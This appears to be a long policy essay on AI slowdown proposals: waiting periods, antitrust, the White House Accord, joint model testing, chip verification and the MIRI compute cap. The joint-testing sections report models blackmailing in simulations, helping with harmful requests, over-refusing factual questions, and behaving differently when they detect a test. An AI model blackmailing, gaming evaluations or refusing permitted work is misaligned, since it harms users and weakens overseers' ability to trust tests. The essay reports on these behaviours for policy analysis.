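If AI research speeds up tenfold, a 90-day wait limits the company to fewer than four new models a year instead of twenty. If research speeds up twofold, the same wait makes each model take only 50% longer. The rule therefore has the most effect when research is accelerating rapidly, as Amodei intends. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted has much less effect in either case.

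The temptation to cheat also grows with the speed-up. A company that ignored the 90-day wait would save 45 days at the lower speed-up and 81 days at the higher one, and 81 days may be its whole lead over the next company. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because, as The New Indian Express observes, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Enforcing the waiting period therefore depends on the evaluators inside the companies. The rule also needs a clear definition of "much more capable", or a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

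Amodei still opposes a complete pause, and some critics want much stricter limits than he does. Representative Greg Casar replied that the United States must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that protect it from competitors. In October 2025 he spoke of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Axios reported in December 2026 that he made the same charge against the November plan.

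David Sacks replied to the September essay by telling the companies to go ahead and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI "are the frontier" and need nobody's permission to do so. He wrote that demanding their preferred regulations first would look like blackmail.

Sacks is right that either company could do more alone. If the two leaders were pulling away from everyone else, each would have only one rival to worry about, and the 80% in the example above would apply instead of the 93%. But Amodei thinks the leading American companies are only months apart. If so, Google, Meta or xAI could overtake two companies that slowed down for long.

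The worry about who would profit also has some merit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich companies could afford to follow the rules, and notes personal and financial links between Anthropic and METR, the evaluation group that investigated the July incident. But several details of Amodei's plan fit the charge poorly. He would exempt smaller companies, let states pass stricter laws and leave developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably have asked for at least a ban on stricter state laws and a shield from liability. The plan could still help Anthropic while also reducing the danger. Its effect on competitors will depend largely on where an agency sets the thresholds.

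### Antitrust law

Sacks also wrote that the easiest way for the companies not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". Such an agreement might be illegal, depending largely on its form. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that under the *per se* rule, courts condemn some agreements outright, including price-fixing and bare promises to restrict output, however good the motive. Under the more lenient "rule of reason", courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

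| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself to slow | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies share technical warnings about threats | Low, if they leave out prices and business plans |
| Companies pay for joint safety research but set their own timetables | Lower than for an agreed slowdown |
| Each company signs separately with the same auditor | Between a voluntary slowdown and a formal pact |
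| Companies formally promise one another to slow | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |

A company can lawfully slow down alone, but that would achieve little, according to Lawfare. Lawyers disagree about whether a formal pact to slow down together would be lawful. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the end and is lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have trapped themselves by talking about slowing down instead of joint safety procedures that happened to delay some releases.

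Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more receptive. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, he thinks existing law leaves room for safety work and has offered to meet any company with a concern. He pointed to official guidance from 2014 on sharing information about cyberattacks, but that guidance does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development.

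On 18 September four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, accusing them of agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint that relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that he knew the risk.

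The lawsuit makes it harder for companies to promise to slow down if others do. A company in the example above will slow only if it is confident that its rivals will too, and the simplest way to give it that confidence is for each rival to make this promise publicly. The plaintiffs are now quoting such statements. A law ordering every company to slow would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

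Antitrust law is therefore a good reason to stay out of a formal pact that lacks government support, but not to delay admitting evaluators or lengthening safety tests, which a company can do alone. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting such work. A company that wanted to go further could submit a narrow, detailed plan to the Justice Department, which has a procedure for saying in advance whether it would challenge it. If the department objected, the company would have a much stronger legal excuse for holding back.

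### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the one-page document has four layers: each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, has an internal team check those controls, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and puts an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight.

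The Accord is entirely voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor, and two companies could pass quite different tests. The companies are supposed to work out shared standards at regular meetings, and governments may later turn those standards into law.

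The Accord also sets no limit on the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. The lack of a limit may explain why Zuckerberg, who had not endorsed the September call, was willing to sign. The auditors could become useful if Congress later adopted something like Amodei's waiting period, because they would already be inside the companies. For now, an auditor who found a dangerous model halfway through training could report it to the board but could not make the company stop.

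## Joint testing of AI models

The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to let outsiders test their models, but not to slow development. Governments have been making the same choice since 2024. Testing is easier to agree on because a party gives up very little of its lead. Letting a rival test a finished model takes some staff time and perhaps embarrasses the company, while stopping a training run may lose it customers. Testing is also useful even if the other side later drops out, because a developer can still fix any faults found in its model. This reasoning works as long as the models are already public and nothing depends on the results, and cooperation has mostly not gone much beyond such cases.

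### OpenAI and Anthropic swap models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day. Both companies tested only models that were already on sale, through developer APIs. Each switched off some of the filters around its own models because they would have blocked the test questions.

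| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Subjects | Helping with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Following the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, inventing facts, scheming |
| Best result | o3 behaved as well as Claude or better on most tests | Claude was very good at keeping secret instructions secret |
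| Worst result | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | Claude refused as many as 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy |

The harmful requests included planning terrorist attacks and making bombs. The models usually complied with a plain request, though the testers had given them background instructions that encouraged this. In another simulation, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic did not find any model from either company to be badly misaligned.

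Both companies warned against exact comparisons, with good reason. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a set-up built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI's automatic grader misgraded some of Claude's answers. Once OpenAI accounted for these errors, Claude matched o3 in one of the jailbreak tests.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, between the testing and the publication of the results, and Anthropic did not get to test it. Testing an unreleased model would have been more useful, because its developer could still have fixed any problems before anyone used it.

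No second exchange appears to have been made public. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain "a small part" of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising, and thought publishing test materials would reach more people. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Without a rival's consent, a company can test any model it can buy or download. It needs consent mainly to test models before release or with their filters switched off.

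### The government institutes

Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members include the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China. The network has published three joint tests.

| | Basic skills, 2024 | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore | All listed members except the US | All listed members except the US |
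| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, questions in 14 languages | About 700 prompts on crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks, in ten languages | 156 tasks on fraud and leaked data, in nine languages, plus 119 hacking puzzles |
| Main finding | Small differences in method moved scores by more than 5 points | Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English | On average, one model passed 46% of the fraud and data tasks and the other 23% |

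The first exercise used tests that the model was bound to do well on, so that the institutes could compare methods. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports scores on school maths problems of 96.4% for the American team, 94.8% for the British and 89.9% for Singapore. The three teams shared their code and found that they had set different length limits and read the model's answers in different ways. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%. If a treaty had banned models that scored above 90%, the original scores would have led Singapore to clear this model and the other two teams to ban it, even though nobody had cheated.

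*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in every language tested came within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning but then provided part of the harmful instructions.

The agents, which are models that can use tools to do things like send emails or move money, did worse. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that the better of the two agents passed 57% of tasks in its best language. That figure partly reflects incompetence, because an agent also failed if it bungled a harmless task. Incompetence could also make agents look safer. Canadian testers found that agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task but couldn't finish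 it. The testers expect these agents to become more dangerous as their Farsi improves.

Neither report reveals which model got which score. This makes it easier for institutes to take part, since no company is embarrassed, but it also means nobody can use the results to decide whether a particular model should be on the market. The institutes acknowledged this and said their main aim was to improve their methods.

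The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, members met in Seoul in the summer of 2026, completed their first guide to good practice, and plan to work on agents next.

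*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, a guide from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers automated tests that already exist. Its stated exclusions include attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps people do things they could not do alone. Those are the tests a government would most need to decide whether a model was dangerous.

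The United States remains a member and hosted a meeting in December 2025. Its testing centre is not listed as a participant in the exercise, but it wrote some of the code for the hacking puzzles. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that runs the centre, said the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

### Proving which model took the test

Suppose China reports that a new model scored below an agreed limit on a test of biological weapons knowledge. American officials would want proof, but the developer would not want to hand over the model, and the Americans would not want to share their questions, partly because the developer could train the model to answer them incorrectly.

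Scher and Thiergart think a trusted execution environment could help. This is a sealed-off part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. A proof could work like this:

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the model at all, and gives it to the testers.
2. Both sides read and approve the test program, including its length limits and scoring rules, and take its fingerprint as well.
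3. The developer loads the encrypted model into the sealed area, the testers load their encrypted questions, and the program runs.
4. The chip produces a report with the score and the fingerprints, and signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip. The testers check the signature.
5. The testers confirm that the model the developer is training or selling has the same fingerprint. Otherwise the developer could have submitted a weaker one.

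Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this to be available soon after 2024, but warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. Anyone who extracted the secret key could sign any score they liked. The Chinese government would also have to trust the chip's designer, which today would probably be an American company.

The fifth step is harder than it looks because developers update their models often, and every update changes the fingerprint. The two sides would need a rule for when to repeat the test. A matching fingerprint also does not show whether the developer has a stronger model it never declared. To rule that out, inspectors would have to check how the developer was using its other chips.

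Grading is a further obstacle, because a program can mark a maths problem but somebody has to judge whether an agent behaved safely. When Seah and colleagues used two AI models as judges, one model's grades differed from those of human graders in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23 to 41%. If people have to read the answers instead, the answers can't stay sealed inside the chip.

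Even a perfect proof would show only what the model did on that occasion. On a reading test in the 2024 pilot, the American team spent longer improving its instructions to the model and scored 82.7, compared with 73.3 for the British team. A developer that wants a low score can put little effort into the instructions. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and a signature on a chip would not reveal this. The International AI Safety Report (2026), by more than 100 experts, warns that some models can already tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour. In the agent exercise, one agent helped make a fake identity while describing the job as a simulation.

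### Why a party might put off testing

A test can reveal how strong a country's model is, which the country may want to hide, whether it is ahead or behind. The test itself can also reveal secrets. The American government is drawing up a test of hacking ability that is classified partly because the passing mark could reveal what the government's own hackers can do.

A bad test result may also oblige the developer to act. GPT-5.6 was released in stages in June 2026 because of fears about hacking, with the White House approving OpenAI's early customers one by one. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* called this the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing system for frontier models, though it had no settled standard for what made one safe. A developer that cannot predict what a result will lead to has a reason to test late or keep the results to itself.

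Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that an outside test will uncover a dangerous ability. The company gains 2 in customers' trust from a clean result and loses 10 through delay and repairs from a bad one. The test is then worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6, so the company would rather not test if it considers only these effects. But if the ability exists and somebody discovers it after release, the company loses 20. Testing becomes the better choice if the company thinks a dangerous ability would have more than about a 27% chance of being discovered after release. Laws that make developers report incidents or pay for the harm they cause would therefore encourage testing, even without requiring it.

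The need for better tests is a poor excuse for putting off joint testing of public models, because the institutes found the faults in their methods by testing together. It is a better reason for refusing to let a test decide whether a model may be released.

### Could the United States and China test together?

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of autumn 2026, argues that the two governments lack the right institutions as well as trust. In both countries, the officials with power don't know how to test frontier models, and the people with that expertise have little say.

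On the American side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most expertise. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let it test their models, but the arrangements are all voluntary and it cannot block a release. Its political position is weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its test results temporarily. The Department of Energy has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in top-secret facilities since 2024, but that work would be hard to share with China.

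China has no equivalent agency. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presented abroad in February 2025, is a network of institutes that does no testing of its own, though some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another capable member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist. The Cyberspace Administration of China can require security assessments before a company offers a chatbot to the public, but it specialises in controlling online information, and no Chinese body combines such power with expertise in frontier risks.

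Access is another point of dispute. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, and officials in Washington tend to interpret this as a request for American technology. The United States has easier access to Chinese models than China has to American ones. CAISI can download many Chinese models and test them without asking, as it did with DeepSeek's. The best American models are closed, and in June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using one of them.

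Asia Society expects any joint arrangement to take at least one to two years. It suggests biological and nuclear risks as the easiest place to start, because neither country wants terrorists to have such weapons. It considers hacking more sensitive, because each government suspects the other of doing it.

Its argument about bureaucracy explains why talks produce so little follow-up, but it probably overstates how much has to be in place before a first test. Three institutes completed the 2024 pilot in about two months, using a model anyone could download. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could do the same if their governments let them. The missing institutions are a real obstacle to testing each other's unreleased models, which would require much more, including the proofs described above and someone on each side with the authority to act on a bad result.

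### Britain's "Manchester Compact"

Unlike the network of institutes, the G20 includes both the United States and China. Britain will chair it in 2027, and on 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed using the position to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
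- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of criminals.

None of them limits training compute or the pace of development. The third comes closest to joint testing, and Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's help. The institute is also due to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

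Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a separate British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. One argument for this order is that Britain has few frontier developers, and a strict law in one medium-sized market might lead foreign companies to release their models elsewhere. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes the government's aim as a "coalition of the willing", and such a coalition would reduce that risk.

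The summit's timing is harder to defend. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27 and 28 November 2027. By then, the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's September warning about swarms of AI agents will have passed. Burnham himself acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Parliament could require independent checks on models sold in Britain while diplomats negotiate, and a working law would give them an example to show other governments. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes a binding G20 agreement unlikely, which weakens the case for waiting.

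### A step towards limits, or a substitute for them?

Supporters of joint testing hope that it will build the trust and skills that a compute agreement needs, and the 2024 pilot offers some evidence for this. If Washington and Beijing accuse each other of faking a score, it will help to have engineers on both sides who know that honest teams' scores can differ by several points and who have resolved such a difference before.

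The skills used in joint testing carry over less well to enforcing a cap on training compute. Inspectors would have to count chips and find out what they are being used for, which has little to do with testing a model's answers about fraud in Farsi. Testing is much better preparation for the kind of limit Amodei prefers, which would depend on what a model can do, because governments cannot enforce a limit on an ability such as hacking until they agree on how to measure it.

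The opposing worry is that governments test models together to look as if they are acting. Fearon expected this of governments that see no way to enforce a serious arms agreement. The language and agent exercises fit this worry well. They hid the scores of individual models, committed nobody to act on a bad result, and do not list the country with the strongest models among their participants.

There is little evidence, though, that joint testing has displaced a compute agreement, because no such agreement was close in 2024 or has been since. The exercises were cheap and uncovered errors that would have caused trouble in a real inspection, which is reason enough to continue them and to invite China to the next one. The exercises would do more to prepare for limits if the participants published each model's scores and agreed beforehand which results would delay a release.

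## The MIRI proposal to cap training compute, and the wait for verification

A common objection to a cap on training compute is that the parties should wait until somebody can check well enough what each side's chips are doing. The agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted in November 2025 is a good test of this objection because it spells out what each government would have to check.

### The terms

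The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council on which each holds a veto. A technical body beneath it would register chips, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. Other countries would have a reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders.

| Type of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
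| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden, with the same possible exemptions |

Under the proposal, everyone could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained above the cap by mid-2025. Like Amodei, Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so the proposal caps compute instead.

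Under the proposal, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a cluster too small to register could not easily break the cap.

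A catalogue of past innovations in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that caps on compute alone would not dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms. The draft therefore also bans research that would:

- make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- let developers spread a forbidden training run over many small sites
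- improve AI chips

Inspectors would interview researchers, and auditors would work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret programme. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people testing a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to catch.

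A government that suspected a hidden site could request an inspection at 24 hours' notice. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. They would then depend on their own spies and satellites to monitor each other. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, air strikes on data centres. That threat is more credible against a small country than against one with nuclear weapons.

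A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. A government that wanted to leave to race would have every reason to keep them, which is the commitment problem again. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the two powers permanently shut off each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

The agreement has no end date. Members might lift the limits once researchers had spent years solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and agreed on which methods work. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

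### What the parties would give up

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would sacrifice the American lead and some useful AI, and would hurt industry and financial markets. A government could also use the tracking of chips and researchers to control its own citizens, though Scher and colleagues think an unrestrained race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny.

The biggest political obstacle in Washington is probably America's lead in AI, which Trump has already cited as a reason not to slow down. Under the cap, American companies could keep selling their existing models, but they could no longer use their advantage in chips to train stronger ones.

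Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these costs. A president who thought the chance was far lower could reasonably refuse. Better verification would not change that, because it can win over only governments that would accept the terms if they could check that others were complying.

### Which checks are ready

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and watching known ones. New chips are the easiest to track because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory those processors need. If inspectors lost track of new chips, governments could stop production.

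Hidden chips are harder, and the difficulty depends on the size of the site.

| H100s at the site | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Huge power use and heavy transmission lines |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Cooling towers on a building too small to need them |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 117 days | Almost nothing, since it all fits in a 12-metre container |

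Koopmanschap and Barten judge that governments could still find most sites of about 10,000 H100s, but that their chances fall sharply below that size. They cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In its sample, it found every one that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s draw, and missed all four smaller ones. If a government deliberately hid its sites, outsiders could not rule out one with even 100,000 chips.

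Sales records help investigators trace frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips this way. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million untraced.

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they have several ways to watch it:

- **Inspectors and cameras** could start work now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and visits alone leave gaps.
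- **Switching chips off** is also possible now, and inspectors can confirm it easily, but the owner loses the use of the chips.
- **Slower cables** between groups of chips would make a large training run impractical while still letting customers use finished models, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.
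- **Re-running work** would let inspectors check a sample of what an owner says its chips did. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code.
- **Recording network traffic** would give inspectors raw evidence to examine later. The device for this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is still a schematic design.
- **Secure monitoring hardware** on the chips would let inspectors check them from a distance. Scher and colleagues expect a version that can withstand a capable government to take two to five years.

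Inspectors need more than the owner's records. For example, a site with 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations about 315 times a year. If inspectors verified 99% of the chips' working time, the remaining 1% would still be enough for three forbidden training runs. To rule out even one such run through accounting alone, they would have to verify about 99.7%. Slower cables could make the unverified time much less useful to someone trying to cheat.

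Governments could therefore check known data centres today if they gave foreign inspectors enough access or switched off enough chips. Governments that hold off on verifying these sites are waiting for cheaper and less intrusive methods.

### When proof of compliance is dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why states care so much about intrusive inspections. A state can prove it is keeping an arms agreement by letting foreign inspectors look everywhere, and employing them usually costs a tiny fraction of what an arms race does. But inspectors who see enough to be sure of compliance may also learn how to defeat the state in a war.

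In their model, state B could secretly build a weapon, and state A watches for it. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone finds out. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. The deal is worth S more to the two states together than its collapse. A successful attempt is worth G more to B than being punished, and δ is the weight that B gives to the next period. If inspections reveal nothing else of military value, A can offer B good enough terms to keep it honest when

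δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the most B can expect to lose by being found out, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. Suppose S = 2, G = 10, k = 0.2 and δ = 0.95. A must be able to detect at least 33% of failed attempts if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and at least 87% if the chance is 20%. Anything that speeds up a secret advance therefore increases the amount of inspection a deal needs.

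Inspection also has an upper limit, beyond which A learns so much about B's defences that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If B could safely allow only enough inspection for A to detect 60% of failed attempts, a deal would be possible in the first case but not in the second.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the service that guarded him. The CIA, which was helping his opponents, had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

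Better methods can make verification less intrusive. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. American officials later devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less dangerous, and the two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

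Inspecting data centres is risky because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. Inspectors may need a close look to tell which is happening, and they might then see trade secrets, private data or the models themselves. But private companies own most large data centres, which usually contain fewer military secrets than a missile base. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and suggests that preparation could make secrecy worries about AI chips manageable too.

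Military data centres are the hardest case for verification. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues worry that other members might think this unfair, and the arrangement would also give a government that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do so.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and concludes that AI arms control in general is unlikely to succeed, but that a ban on developing superintelligence could work even without ideal inspections. In the model, one possible reason is that a government that expected a secret superintelligence to destroy it too would gain nothing from building one, so G would be low and light inspection would be enough. The government would be much more tempted to cheat if it expected to control the superintelligence and dominate its rivals.

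### How better algorithms weaken a cap

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write the draft agreement, so he has a reason to stress urgency, but even the lowest estimate, if it holds, means that a fixed cap would allow more capable models each year.

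DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it has fallen threefold each year since then, an equally capable model would take about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in December 2026 and would fall under the proposed cap, which R1 exceeds.

The technical body could respond by lowering the cap, at first for 30 days and then permanently if the Executive Council agreed. But a lower cap is harder to enforce because smaller sites can exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a method of enforcement stops working the "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Tracking new chips and watching known ones are less sensitive to the threshold, because inspectors follow individual chips.

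Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, the level at which two other treaty proposals set their ban. A government willing to train it in secret for 117 days needs a site with 100,000 H100s. The table shows how large the site would have to be if the parties waited before signing.

| Years of waiting | Compute needed falls 3 times a year | Compute needed falls 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
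| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 28 |
| 5 | 410 | Less than 1 |

If 10,000 H100s is the breaking point, the slower rate reaches it after about 25 months and the faster one in less than seven. Secure monitoring hardware would arrive just in time at the slower rate if it took two years to be ready, and too late at either rate if it took five. The hardware would help mainly with known and newly made chips, and do little about older chips at undeclared sites.

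These figures are rough. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires, and algorithms may not improve at a steady rate. The detection threshold of 10,000 H100s comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But as chips improve, a site with the same computing power will use less electricity and be harder to notice.

Inspection would become much harder if somebody trained a dangerous model before the agreement began. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest publicly downloadable models take up about a terabyte, so a government could easily hide a copy and could hardly prove that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to check what small clusters were running, as well as what large ones were training.

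The MIRI draft avoids most of this work by assuming that existing models cannot do much to advance AI research by themselves. That assumption was reasonable in August 2025, but Amodei's call for a waiting period suggests that it is less reasonable now. If current models already speed up research substantially, an agreement signed now would need some of the more intrusive checks from the start.

### When waiting for verification makes sense

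Barnett considers weaknesses in chip monitoring reversible, the spread of hidden chips difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Governments could sign an agreement with crude inspections and improve them later, but if they waited for better inspections, they could not make researchers forget what they had learned in the meantime. This is a strong reason for a government that accepts the terms of a cap to start with inspectors, cameras and some idle chips.

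Waiting for a tool is easier to defend when it would solve a specific secrecy problem and people are building it, as they were with the missile sensor. A government might reasonably keep foreign inspectors out of its military data centres until they could check them without exposing the other work done there. It has less reason to delay inspections of ordinary commercial sites.

Governments can also use the wait to compile a register of their chips. Scher and colleagues think engineers could fit existing chips with secure monitoring hardware in one to two years if governments were already tracking them. A register would therefore shorten the wait, and their plan to phase in the agreement begins with such disclosures.

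Waiting does the most harm when nobody prepares in the meantime. Scher and colleagues took their estimate that secure monitoring hardware would take two to five years from a 2024 study. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that study and still thought it would take that long. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Announcing a cap several years ahead without first registering chips could therefore leave inspectors with more hidden sites to find.

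## Plan A: a US–China deal built so that it can be reversed

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would stop training stronger models, possibly for decades. Plan A would let them continue training them and build far more computing power than they have now, as long as each could disable the other's if the deal broke down. The plan comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, heads the group. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended with AI either wiping out humanity or leaving a few people in control of everyone else.

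### A recommendation in the form of a story

Kokotajlo and his five co-authors recommend Plan A but do not predict it. In their story, the American government makes good decisions throughout, while China and everybody else follow their own interests. But they stand by their account of what would happen if governments adopted the plan. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, co-author Ryan Greenblatt says the plan "isn't likely to happen" but thinks something like it is worth pushing for.

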